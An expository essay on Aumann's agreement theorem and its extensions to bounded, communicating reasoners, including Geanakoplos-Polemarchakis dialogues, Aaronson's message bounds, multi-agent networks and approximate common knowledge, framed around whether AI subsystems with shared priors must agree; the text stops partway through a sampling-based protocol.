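# Whether bounded AI reasoners with shared priors must agree

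## What Aumann's theorem says and what it assumes

Aumann's agreement theorem, a result in probability theory, is the usual starting point for asking whether many AI subsystems with the same initial beliefs and goals can disagree about what to do when each receives different data. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) showed that people with the same starting beliefs "cannot agree to disagree". The theorem concerns two reasoners who start with identical probabilities and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both reasoners know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal.

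A subsystem is one of several AI reasoners that act for the same goal within a larger system. Two subsystems have a disagreement about means when they differ over which action best serves that goal. They often disagree because they assign different probabilities, as when one expects a plan to work and the other does not. A theorem that ruled out such differences in probability would therefore rule out many disagreements about means. But Aumann's theorem is about ideal reasoners, and AI systems are bounded reasoners, with limited communication, memory and computing time. Whether the theorem applies to them depends on exactly what its proof assumes.

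### States, partitions and common knowledge

A state of the world is one complete way things might be, including what each reasoner knows. An event is the set of states in which some statement is true. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, gives an example with four states, in which a stranger is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, both start by giving each state a probability of 1/4. These starting probabilities are their prior, which is called a common prior because both reasoners have the same one.

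Alice then finds out whether the stranger is a man or a woman, and Bob finds out whether the stranger is old or young. Alice still cannot tell an old woman from a young one. Her information partition divides the states into groups whose members she cannot tell apart: {old man, young man} and {old woman, young woman}. Bob's partition is {old man, old woman} and {young man, young woman}. Each group is called a cell. A reasoner knows only which cell contains the true state.

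A posterior is a reasoner's probability for an event after taking the evidence into account. It equals the share of prior probability within the cell containing the true state that belongs to the event. If the stranger is an old woman, Alice's posterior for "the stranger is a woman" is 1 and Bob's is 1/2.

That disagreement isn't odd, because Bob has no idea what Alice has concluded; for all he knows, her posterior is 0. Aumann's theorem applies only when the posteriors are common knowledge, which is a much stronger condition than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without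 end.

Aumann found a short way to check the endless list of conditions for common knowledge. His method starts with the true state and adds every other state in Alice's cell. It then adds every state in any of Bob's cells that overlaps the set so far, does the same with Alice's cells, and keeps alternating until there are no new states to add. Aaronson describes this as zigzagging between the two partitions. The first step gives the states that Alice considers possible. The second gives the states that, as far as Alice can tell, Bob might consider possible, and each later step adds another layer of "she thinks that he thinks". An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every state in the final set, S.

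In the stranger example, the zigzag starts at "old woman", reaches "young woman" through Alice's cell, and then reaches both men through Bob's cells. S contains all four states, so Alice and Bob have common knowledge only that the stranger is one of the four types.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same prior, and at the true state it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for an event E is *a* and Bob's is *b*. Then *a* = *b*.

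Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence" because the proof takes a few lines once the definitions are in place. The symbol *p* denotes the common prior.

1. Find S, the set that the zigzag produces. Since it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is *a*, her posterior equals *a* at every state in S.
2. S is made up of whole cells of Alice's partition, with no overlaps and nothing left over. Call them S₁, S₂ and so on.
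3. Within each cell her posterior is the share of the cell that belongs to E, so *p*(E ∩ Sⱼ) = *a* × *p*(Sⱼ).
4. Add these equations up over all her cells. The result is *p*(E ∩ S) = *a* × *p*(S).
5. S is also made up of whole cells of Bob's partition, and the same steps give *p*(E ∩ S) = *b* × *p*(S).
6. The left-hand sides are the same number, so *a* = *b*.

For example, suppose S has a prior probability of 0.6, and Alice's partition divides it into cells with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If her posterior for E is 0.4 in each cell, the parts of E inside those cells have probabilities 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, for a total of 0.24. Bob's partition may divide S differently, say into cells of 0.25 and 0.35, but if his posterior is also constant across S, it must be 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4.

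The proof also shows that the posterior the two share is the prior probability of E given S, which is the probability an outsider would assign to E if they knew only what is common knowledge between the two. The same steps work for any number of reasoners, so with fifty subsystems, each one's posterior would have to equal that same probability.

### Aumann's four-state example

Alice and Bob can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as an example from Aumann shows. The example has four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Alice's partition is {α, β} and {γ, δ}, Bob's is {α, β, γ} and {δ}, and the event is {α, δ}.

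| True state | States Alice considers possible | Alice's posterior | States Bob considers possible | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | α, β | 1/2 | α, β, γ | 1/3 |
| β | α, β | 1/2 | α, β, γ | 1/3 |
| γ | γ, δ | 1/2 | α, β, γ | 1/3 |
| δ | γ, δ | 1/2 | δ | 1 |

Let the true state be α. Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice considers only α and β possible, and Bob's posterior is 1/3 in both, so she knows it. Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 in every state. They disagree even though each knows the other's posterior.

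Bob does not know that Alice knows his posterior. He cannot rule out γ, and if the state were γ, Alice could not rule out δ, where his posterior would be 1. Starting from α and repeatedly adding the states that Alice or Bob could not rule out, we reach all four states. Bob's posterior is not the same in all of them, so step 1 of the proof fails for him. The averaging still works, because his posterior is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which averages to Alice's posterior of 1/2. Once Alice and Bob begin to announce their posteriors, their information changes, and such exchanges can lead them to agree.

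### The assumptions

The first assumption is the common prior. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. If that is right, every difference in probability comes from a difference in information. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily.

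Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that Aumann's model assumes more than a shared prior. The prior is fixed across all states, so the reasoners also have common knowledge of which prior they share. Lederman's counterexample has six states and two reasoners, Evens and Odds, who each assign a probability to the event {2, 4, 6}. Evens has the uniform prior in every state and learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, so Evens's posterior is always 1/2. Odds learns only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In the first three states, Odds also has the uniform prior, and the posterior is 1/3. In the last three, Odds has a prior that gives state 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other state 1/9, and the posterior is again 1/3. If the true state is 1, the two have the same prior and both update correctly, but they lack common knowledge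 that their priors match, and it is common knowledge that Evens's posterior is 1/2 and Odds's is 1/3.

The theorem also requires common knowledge that everyone updates correctly, meaning that each posterior is the share of the cell that belongs to the event. In another of Lederman's examples, six states are equally likely and the event is {1, 6}. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6} and has a posterior of 1/3 either way. Diotima learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. She correctly arrives at 1/2 in the first case, but would wrongly arrive at 1/2 in the second case too. If the true state is 1, neither has made a mistake, but because Diotima would have made one in the other case, their posteriors of 1/3 and 1/2 can be common knowledge. Aumann noted that people may suspect each other of errors in calculating posteriors, and for reasoners with limited computing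 time that suspicion will often be justified.

Honest reports are the obvious way for posteriors to become common knowledge, though they are not part of the theorem's mathematics. Aumann observed that posteriors become common knowledge if the two tell each other their posteriors and trust each other. Aaronson states the requirement more fully, as common knowledge of each other's honesty and rationality. It would not be enough for Bob to be honest and for Alice to believe him. If Bob suspects that Alice doubts his word, he does not know that she knows his posterior, so it is not common knowledge, and it fails at the same step as in the four-state example.

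Common knowledge of the posteriors looks like the hardest assumption to meet, since no real exchange of messages is perfectly reliable, but the theorem is fairly robust to small departures from it. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) define a version of common knowledge with two margins of error in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*. The first margin allows each reasoner to be slightly unable to tell whether the relevant event has occurred, and the second allows the claim about the posteriors to fail in a small part of that event. They prove that the gap between the posteriors then has an upper limit that depends on the two margins, and their results cover communication over a noisy channel.

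A simple case shows why. Suppose both reasoners can tell exactly whether the event has occurred, and their posteriors are *a* and *b* in all but a fraction *x* of it. Then the first reasoner's average posterior over the event is within *x* of *a*, and the second's is within *x* of *b*. The two averages are equal, so *a* and *b* differ by at most 2*x*. In the four-state example, the exceptional part is state δ, which has probability 1/4. The bound is therefore 1/2, and the actual gap is 1/6.

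Finally, each reasoner must know how the other's partition divides up the states, so Alice must know what Bob would have learned in every possible situation. This seems like a strong assumption, but Aumann thought it did not make the theorem less general, because a state is a complete description of the world, including how each person receives information. If Alice is unsure whether Bob has read a certain report, we can split each state in two, one in which he has read it and one in which he has not. Her uncertainty about Bob's partition then becomes uncertainty about which state is true.

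The argument is good but incomplete. One could write the reasoners' priors and updating rules into the description of the state in the same way. Lederman does this, and the theorem fails once priors or rules can differ from state to state.

The argument also does not show that information comes in partitions. Lederman imagines an observer, Clarisse, who looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres. She cannot tell a height of 10 centimetres from 10.5, or 10.5 from 11, but she can tell 10 from 11. The groups of states she cannot tell apart overlap, so adding up over them would count some rectangles more than once. In Lederman's experiment, a fair eight-sided die selects what she sees, and five of the eight outcomes count as "extreme". Clarisse's probability for an extreme outcome is 1/2 whatever the die shows. Her companion Walter, who sees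 nothing, has a probability of 5/8, and both probabilities are common knowledge.

Aumann's proof also needs a technical condition, that every possible combination of evidence has a prior probability above zero. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) gives an example of disagreement when this condition fails. Two reasoners share a prior that puts all its weight on one state, and then both receive evidence that rules this state out. Bayes' rule does not determine what they should believe next. One becomes certain that an event has happened, and the other becomes certain that it has not. Each is also certain of the other's view, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

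Yang and Brandenburger also prove that in other respects agreement needs less than Aumann assumed. Instead of sharing a prior over all states, the two reasoners need only assign the same probabilities given the smallest event around the true state that both could receive as information. They must also be certain of their own beliefs, and anything a reasoner is certain of must be part of that reasoner's information. Aumann's proof already suggests that a common prior over all states is unnecessary, since it uses the prior only inside S.

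### From beliefs to actions

Subsystems with a common goal have to settle on actions as well as probabilities. Bonanno and Nehring's survey *Agreeing to Disagree* (1997) describes how Cave and Bacharach extended the theorem to actions in the 1980s. In one illustration of the extension, two detectives from the same police school work separately on a murder. The night before they must decide whom to arrest, they meet by chance and tell each other their plans, but none of their clues. By the next morning their plans are common knowledge, and they arrest the same person.

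The result holds for any shared decision rule that satisfies the sure-thing principle. Suppose a detective would arrest the butler if a bloodstain were type A, and would do the same for types B, AB and O. Then she should arrest him without waiting for the lab result. This principle replaces the averaging step in Aumann's proof. A reasoner who picks the action with the highest expected value satisfies it, because an action that is best in every cell of S is also best over S. So ideal subsystems that share a prior and a measure of success must favour the same action, ties aside, if their views on what the whole system should do are common knowledge.

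Agreement is less certain when reasoners follow rules of thumb. Bonanno and Nehring recount a counterexample by Moses and Nachum in which police officers follow a reasonable-looking procedure with three suspects, A, B and C. An officer who has ruled out exactly one suspect must arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet. An officer who has ruled out none of them must not arrest anyone. Columbo has ruled out C, so he intends to arrest A. Maigret has no clues, and he learns nothing useful from Columbo's plan, because Columbo would also arrest A if he had ruled out B. It becomes common knowledge that Columbo will make an arrest and Maigret will not. Two AI subsystems that ran the same heuristic instead of weighing expected outcomes could end up in the same position.

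### Evidence and accuracy

Even when every assumption holds, reasoners can agree without having shared their evidence. If the event in the stranger example is "an old woman or a young man", Alice, who knows the sex, has a posterior of 1/2, and so does Bob, who knows the age. This is true in all four states, so their agreement is common knowledge. Yet the pooled estimate, which a reasoner would reach with everyone's evidence, is either 1 or 0, because sex and age together determine whether the event is true.

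The theorem also doesn't imply that the agreed probability is close to the truth. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who share a prior over seven candidate laws of nature and initially give a false hypothesis a probability of 75%. They run different experiments, which move one of them to 86% and the other to 71%. They then exchange estimates until their posteriors are common knowledge, and agree on 78%. Neither scientist makes a mistake, but both end up more confident in the false hypothesis than they were before the experiments.

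## Two ideal reasoners who exchange estimates until they agree

Aumann's theorem applies once the reasoners' posteriors are common knowledge, but it does not explain how they become common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two reasoners who share a prior and have finite information partitions will reach the same probability just by telling each other their current estimates and revising them.

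Later authors call this procedure the standard protocol. Alice announces her estimate. Bob works out which states would have led her to announce that number, discards the rest, and announces his revised estimate. Alice does the same with his number, and they keep taking turns without ever mentioning any evidence.

### Why the conversation must end

An announcement is informative if it splits at least one cell of the listener's partition, which happens when the speaker would announce different estimates in different parts of that cell. A partition of *n* states can be split at most *n* − 1 times before every cell holds a single state. With two partitions, there can therefore be at most 2(*n* − 1) informative announcements, after which the partitions and estimates stop changing.

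Once announcements stop splitting cells, Alice's estimate must be the same throughout each of Bob's cells, because otherwise her next announcement would split one. It is also the same throughout each of her own cells, so moving between states that share a cell in either partition never changes her estimate. Her estimate is therefore common knowledge. The same is true of Bob's, so the two estimates are equal by Aumann's theorem.

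In Aumann's four-state example, where the event is {α, δ} and the true state is α, Alice starts at 1/2 and Bob at 1/3. If Bob speaks first, the conversation goes like this:

1. Bob says 1/3. He would have said 1 in state δ, so δ is now out of the question for both of them. This doesn't change Alice's estimate, because she had already ruled out δ. But it changes what she would say in state γ. There she could not have told γ from δ before Bob spoke, and now she would know that the state was γ and say 0.
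2. Alice says 1/2. Bob can now rule out γ, which leaves him with α and β.
3. Bob says 1/2, and they agree.

If Alice had opened the conversation, her 1/2 would have told Bob nothing. It became informative only because Bob had spoken first.

### Aumann's coins

Aumann gives a more familiar example with a coin of unknown bias. Alice and Bob start by treating every bias as equally likely, and they want to estimate the probability that the next toss will land heads. With this prior, someone who has seen *h* heads in *n* tosses should answer (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

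Suppose Alice and Bob each privately see one toss, and both know this. Alice sees heads and says 2/3, and Bob sees tails and says 1/3. Each can infer the other's toss from the estimate, so both now know of one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement is harder to reach if neither Alice nor Bob knows how many tosses the other has seen. Suppose Alice sees three heads and a tail, and Bob sees one head and three tails. Their estimates are 4/6 and 2/6, the same 2/3 and 1/3 as before. When Bob hears "2/3", he cannot tell whether Alice has seen one toss, four, or more. Aumann observed that each may then give more weight to their own tosses, so one exchange may not be enough for them to agree.

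He did not work out the numbers, but they are easy to find in a simple version where each person sees either one toss or four, with equal chances, and both announce their estimates at the same time. After hearing "1/3", Alice gives a probability of 21/29 to Bob having seen a single tail, and 8/29 to his having seen one head and three tails. Her estimate should be 4/7 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so she moves to 16/29, or about 55%. By the same reasoning, Bob moves to about 45%. They still disagree, but each can now infer how many tosses the other saw. If Alice had seen only one toss, she would now be at about 48%, so Bob can infer from "55%" that she saw four. Alice can likewise infer from his estimate that he saw four. Between them they have seen four heads and four tails, so on the next exchange both say 1/2.

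In both versions, the reasoners reach the same estimate they would have reached by sharing their tosses. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that this is the normal outcome. If the probabilities in the problem are picked at random, then with probability 1 the reasoners reach the pooled estimate in a single step, because different evidence always leads to a different estimate. The exceptions are cases where two estimates tie. But the result requires the reasoners to announce their estimates with unlimited precision, so that one number can encode everything the speaker has seen.

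### Conversations that look irrational

Where there are ties, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct, for any number *n*, a case in which the two reasoners repeat the same conflicting estimates for *n* − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. Each repetition rules out some states, but none that would change the estimates.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) later proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite list of alternating estimates could have come from two ideal reasoners with a common prior. The only exception is a list in which one of them announces 0 or 1 and the other does not agree at once. A step in one of their constructions, rescaled here to a grid of 80 equally likely states, shows how strange the result can be. Alice knows which row contains the true state, and Bob knows which column.

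| | Bob's column 1 | Bob's column 2 | Bob's column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's row 1 | 9 in the event, 3 outside | none | 24 outside |
| Alice's row 2 | none | 3 in the event | 9 outside |
| Alice's row 3 | 24 outside | 8 in the event | none |

Suppose the true state is one of the twelve in the top left corner. Alice says 1/4. Bob learns nothing about her row from this, because a quarter of the states in every row belong to the event. Bob also says 1/4, since 9 of the 36 states in his column belong to it. Their estimates match, but Alice now knows Bob's column, because he would have said 1 in column 2 and 0 in column 3. Nine of the twelve states she still considers possible are in the event, so she says 3/4. Bob infers her row from this and says 3/4 too.

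Matching estimates therefore don't prove that the exchange is over. A rule that halted two subsystems as soon as their estimates matched would have stopped this pair too early, at 1/4. An outsider who reads a single transcript also can't show that the speakers were irrational, unless one of them ignored the other's claim to be certain.

### Why a Bayesian cannot predict how it will be moved

A Bayesian cannot expect a message to raise or lower her estimate on average. If Alice expected Bob's next message to lower hers, she would already have a reason to lower it. A message splits her cell into parts, and her possible new estimates, weighted by the probabilities of those parts, average to her present one. Aumann's proof uses the same averaging.

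In the four-state example, Bob says 1/3 and waits for Alice's reply. In states α and β she will say 1/2 and he will move up by 1/6. In state γ she will say 0 and he will move down by 1/3. He can therefore predict that he will probably move up, but his average move is zero because a move down is half as likely and twice as large.

The economist Robin Hanson found a similar rule for the other party's reply. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson illustrates it with a conversation about whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%, and Alice replies with 90%. In a human argument, she might hope to bring him up to 10% or 15%, but if both are ideal reasoners, his expected answer is 90%. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but his answers must average 90% across all the states in which Alice would say "90%", because the event has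 a 90% probability across those states.

Aaronson applies this rule to everything Alice knows, which is slightly too strong. Suppose there are four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and the event is {1, 3}. Alice learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and says 1/2 either way. Bob learns only whether the state is 1. If Alice knows the state is in {1, 2}, she expects Bob to answer 1 or 1/3 with equal probability. The average is 2/3, so her private evidence leads her to expect a reply above her own estimate. If she had told Bob that evidence, his possible answers would be 1 and 0, which average to her estimate of 1/2. So the rule holds for predictions based on what the two have said to each other. *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (Aaronson 2004), the text of an earlier talk, states this narrower rule, averaging over all the evidence consistent with the messages so far.

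Human arguments don't work this way. People can usually tell in advance which side the other will still be on after the next exchange, and Aaronson remarks that adversaries seldom enter an argument expecting to convince or be convinced. Ideal reasoners don't reach agreement by moving steadily toward the middle, and they may even swap sides. In Bonanno and Nehring's survey, two scientists start at 86% and 71%, move to 78% and 88% after one exchange, and eventually agree at 78%. One such conversation proves little about how the speakers reason, but a large collection could prove more. If listeners regularly stopped short of the number they had just heard, they would not be treating it as an ideal reasoner's estimate.

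### How many messages it takes

Aaronson found that approximate agreement takes far less communication than exact agreement, which can require Alice and Bob to exchange all 2*n* bits if each holds *n* bits of information. He had at first suspected that honest, rational people fail to agree because the conversation, though guaranteed to end, could take too long to be practical.

Alice and Bob (ε, δ)-agree when their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson proved that the standard protocol achieves this after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This bound does not depend on how many bits of evidence they hold. It also applies to estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the expected success of a plan.

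For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000 messages. Halving both numbers to 0.05 multiplies the bound by eight, to 8,000. Aaronson suggests that even rough agreement would transform public debate. His example is any two people agreeing to within 1/4, with probability at least 3/4, on whether unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by 30 centimetres by 2100. The bound in this case is 64 messages.

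The proof uses the average of a reasoner's squared estimate over all states, weighted by the prior. When Alice announces a number, Bob's possible new estimates average to that number. If they vary, the average of their squares exceeds the square of Alice's number by the average squared distance between his new estimate and hers.

The four-state example confirms this. Bob's estimate is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, so his average squared estimate is 1/3. After he speaks, Alice's estimates in the four states are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1, so her average squared estimate is 3/8. The increase is 1/24, which equals the average squared distance between their estimates.

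Suppose that after some message, Alice's and Bob's estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ. The average squared difference between the estimates is then more than δε², so the listener's average squared estimate is higher than the speaker's was by more than δε². The listener speaks next, and if the two still disagree this much, the first speaker's new average squared estimate is higher again by more than δε². Estimates never exceed 1, so neither do their squares, and fewer than 1/(δε²) such increases are possible.

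If the prior expectation is *p*, the average squared estimate starts at *p*² or more and can never exceed *p*. It can therefore rise by at most *p* − *p*², which is never more than 1/4. This cuts the bounds of 1,000 and 8,000 messages to 250 and 2,000.

The theorem's probability of 1 − δ comes from the common prior, so Alice and Bob enter the conversation expecting to agree, but in some unlikely states they may go on disagreeing for much longer. Aaronson notes in his talk that it is easy to construct cases where the standard protocol needs on the order of *n* steps for one particular combination of evidence.

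Knowing when to stop is also hard. The theorem guarantees that they will (ε, δ)-agree after some message within the limit, but they might diverge again after the next one. If Alice declares that they now agree and can finish, her wish to finish is itself evidence that may change Bob's mind. In the talk, Aaronson solves this by choosing the stopping point at random beforehand, from the steps up to 1/(δε²). They then agree within ε when they stop, with probability at least 1 − δ.

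None of these counts includes the time it takes to compute a message, and agreement by itself does not make the estimate accurate.

### Shorter messages

A single estimate can have endless decimal places, so Alice and Bob could exchange an enormous amount of information even in a limited number of messages. Aaronson deals with this by adding an imaginary listener, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate at any point, because they know everything he knows.

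The speaker now sends one of three messages, which takes two bits. "High" means the speaker's estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" means it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" means anything in between. If Alice and Bob are more than ε apart, at least one of them must be more than ε/2 from Charlie. When that person says "high" or "low", Charlie's estimate moves by more than ε/4, and his average squared estimate rises. A message can also shift Bob's estimate towards Charlie's, but then Bob's or Charlie's average squared estimate has risen. While the disagreement lasts, one of the three averages always grows, and none can exceed 1.

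The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. For ε = δ = 0.1, the proof guarantees agreement only after about three million two-bit messages. But the total number of bits no longer depends on how much evidence the reasoners have.

### How close the bound is to the truth

Aaronson also built a case in which the standard protocol is nearly as slow as his bound allows. Alice and Bob each hold a private list of fair coin flips, scored +1 or −1. The quantity they are estimating starts at 1/2 and moves up or down by 2ε for each term in a chain. The first term is Alice's first flip, the second is the product of her first flip and Bob's first, the third is the product of Bob's first and Alice's second, and so on. A product that includes an unknown flip averages to zero, so at the start Alice can evaluate only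 the first term and Bob can evaluate none.

Alice's first announcement reveals her first flip. Bob accounts for it, but he can now also work out the next product, so his estimate again differs from hers by 2ε. His reply reveals his first flip, which lets Alice work out another term. Each message resolves one disagreement but creates another of the same size. With δ fixed at 1/2, the exchange continues for a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε² log(1/ε)), even if the reasoners announce their estimates exactly.

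"Nearly as slow" refers to how fast the number of messages grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 1/2, Aaronson's construction requires about 26 messages, while the general bound is 20,000.

For the same case he proposes an attenuated protocol with only two messages, one from each side. Alice and Bob each send their first *k* flips, where *k* is 8 ln(2/δ), or about 24 for δ = 0.1. They add noise that grows along the list, so that the first flip is almost always reported correctly and the last is reported at random. An abrupt end to the conversation would leave a full disagreement of 2ε, and the growing noise is meant to split this into many small parts that mostly cancel out. The proof is weak where it calculates the final estimates from the true flips, scaled down to allow for the noise, because Alice and Bob have only the noisy reports, and errors in these also push their estimates apart.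 The standard protocol is slow whether or not this step holds.

It is harder to show that every possible protocol must be slow, and the best Aaronson could prove is that some cases require on the order of log(1/ε) bits. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ and want to estimate their average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. To agree within ε, each has to tell the other roughly the leading binary digits of their number. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the proof shows that each must send at least eight bits. For the same values, the two-bit protocol is guaranteed to finish within about 30 billion messages.

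This gap still appears to be open. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes Aaronson's paper as a standout in an area with little other work. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) and *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) both give Aaronson's upper bound as the known result for two reasoners with a common prior.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that when reasoners announce the action they expect to be best instead of a probability, their conversation can use arbitrarily many bits even on problems that need little communication. Subsystems that exchange recommendations this way could therefore take far longer to agree than the decision requires.

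### More than two reasoners

In a large system with many subsystems, each might exchange messages with only a few others. Parikh and Krasucki had already proved that everyone's estimates agree after finitely many messages, as long as there is a route from each reasoner to every other and each link keeps being used. Aaronson proved that for *N* reasoners, a number of messages proportional to *Nd*²/(δε²) is enough for every pair to (ε, δ)-agree. The diameter of the network, *d*, is the largest number of links that a message needs to cross to get from one reasoner to another.

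In his protocol, estimates travel outward from one central reasoner along the branches of a tree and back, repeatedly. The diameter matters because a large disagreement between distant reasoners can be the sum of small ones between neighbours. If two reasoners differ by ε and the path between them through the centre has 2*d* links, some pair of neighbours along it may differ by only ε/(2*d*). Progress depends on the square of that difference, which is where *d*² comes from.

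The layout of the network can therefore matter more than its size. If fifty subsystems all communicate through one of them, the diameter is 2 and *Nd*² is 200. If they instead form a ring, each communicating with its two neighbours, the diameter is 25 and *Nd*² is 31,250. If all pairs must agree at once with probability 1 − δ, each pair must have a failure probability of δ/*N*², which multiplies the bound by another 2,500.

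These results are about reasoners who announce estimates. Bonanno and Nehring report that Parikh and Krasucki also considered private messages that give the value of some other function of the speaker's information, and found that a group exchanging such messages can fail to agree even with a reasonable protocol.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

So far, every message has arrived and both sides have been certain of it. In 1989 Monderer and Samet replaced certainty with a high probability, *p*. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. As with common knowledge, we can avoid checking this endless list by finding a second event that has occurred. Whenever the second event occurs, everyone must give a probability of at least *p* both to it and to the original event.

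Monderer and Samet proved that if two reasoners' posteriors are common *p*-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this bound to 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.95, the bound falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Neeman's bound also limits the gap when *p* is above 0 but no more than 1/2, where the older bound is at least 1 and so excludes no pair of probabilities.

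His proof compares two sets of states, one for each reasoner. Alice's posterior is the same throughout her set, Bob's is the same throughout his, and at least a fraction *p* of each set lies in their overlap. Let *m* be the probability of the event within the overlap. The overlap contributes at least *pm* to each posterior. It also contributes at least *p*(1 − *m*) to each reasoner's probability that the event doesn't happen, so neither posterior can exceed *pm* + (1 − *p*). Both posteriors therefore lie in the same interval of length 1 − *p*.

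A three-state example from Neeman shows that no better bound is possible. For *p* = 0.9, the states have prior probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11, and the event consists of states 1 and 2. Alice cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob cannot tell state 2 from state 3. In state 2, Alice is certain of the event, and Bob assigns it probability 0.9. Each assigns probability 0.9 to state 2, so their posteriors are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.1.

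Common 0.9-belief corresponds to margins of error of at most 1/9 each in the system that Pawlowitsch and colleagues introduced. For such margins, their theorem allows the two estimates to differ by up to 0.3. This bound is looser than Neeman's 0.1, but it also holds when evidence varies continuously and the possible cells cannot be listed one by one. They also extend the result of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis to reasoners who keep learning about a quantity and only approach approximate common knowledge of it.

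## Two reasoners who can only sample and approximate

The limit of 1/(δε²) messages doesn't include the work of computing each message, and exact Bayesian updating requires far too much computation. If *n* yes-or-no facts bear on a question, there are 2ⁿ possible states. An ideal reasoner starts with a probability for each state and has to recalculate after every message. In Aaronson's example of 10,000 facts, the number of states has more than 3,000 digits.

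Bounded reasoners could agree without doing any of this. If Alice and Bob both ignored their evidence and always answered 1/3, they would agree before exchanging any messages. If Bob instead always answered 2/3, they would never agree, however long they talked. Aaronson therefore wants bounded reasoners to reach agreement the way ideal Bayesians would, using a limited amount of computation.

### What a bounded reasoner can do

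Aaronson's bounded reasoners can evaluate the quantity of interest in any fully described state, and they can draw random states consistent with a given body of evidence, each with its probability given that evidence. Suppose Alice wants to know whether a new piece of software will crash. She could answer if she knew every relevant fact. Since she doesn't, she samples many complete scenarios that fit what she knows and estimates the probability of a crash as the share in which the software crashes. With 10,000 scenarios, her estimate will be within 0.02 of the exact posterior probability more than 99.9% of the time, however many states there are.

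Alice must also be able to sample from Bob's point of view, by drawing states consistent with any evidence he might hold. Aaronson considers this the more debatable of the two assumptions. He defends it with Aumann's point about what a state includes, and adds that people do something similar whenever they guess what someone else is thinking. Both abilities can be approximate. He measures the computation required by how often the reasoners use them.

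If Alice and Bob each store *n* bits, Alice could not fit a full model of Bob, including his model of her, in her own memory. Aaronson leaves this puzzle unresolved, but he points out that only a small part of what each person knows is likely to matter to any one topic.

### The simulation

Sampling error can make Alice send the wrong message when her posterior is close to the threshold between two messages. Suppose she should say "high" if her estimate is above 0.6 and "medium" otherwise, and her exact posterior is just above 0.6. An ideal reasoner would always say "high", but Alice's sampled estimate will fall below 0.6 about half the time. Aaronson calls this a knife-edge. The gap between her posterior and 0.6 can be so small that she would need exponentially many evaluations to choose the right message reliably.

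His solution is to change the protocol so that even ideal reasoners add random noise to their messages. Alice rounds her estimate and adds a random amount, with small amounts more likely than large ones. The largest possible amount is between ε/50 and ε/40, or at most 0.0025 when ε = 0.1. Two nearby estimates now produce almost the same distribution of messages. If the noise can reach 0.002 and Alice's sampling error is 0.0001, anyone trying to tell her message from an ideal reasoner's would have an advantage of at most 0.0001/0.002, or 5 percentage points. The noise doubles the limit on the number of messages to 2/(δε²), or 2,000 for ε = δ = 0.1.

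Bob still has to work out which states would have led Alice to send her messages, because the model gives him no way to sample states consistent with them. Both reasoners prepare for this by building a tree of samples before they talk.

1. Alice draws *K* states consistent with her evidence. In each of them, Bob would have some particular evidence.
2. For each of these states, she draws *K* states that Bob would consider possible. For each of those, she draws *K* states that she would consider possible if it were true, and so on, with one level for each message. Bob builds a similar tree from his own evidence.
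3. Alice averages the quantity over her first *K* states, adds noise and announces the result.
4. Bob takes each of his own first *K* states and averages the quantity over the *K* states below it. This approximates what Alice's estimate would be if that state were true. He then weights the state by how likely the noise was to turn that estimate into the number he heard.
5. Bob's new estimate is the weighted average over his first *K* states. He adds noise and announces it. Alice interprets his message in the same way, but she needs a deeper level of her tree, because his estimate depends on how he interpreted hers.

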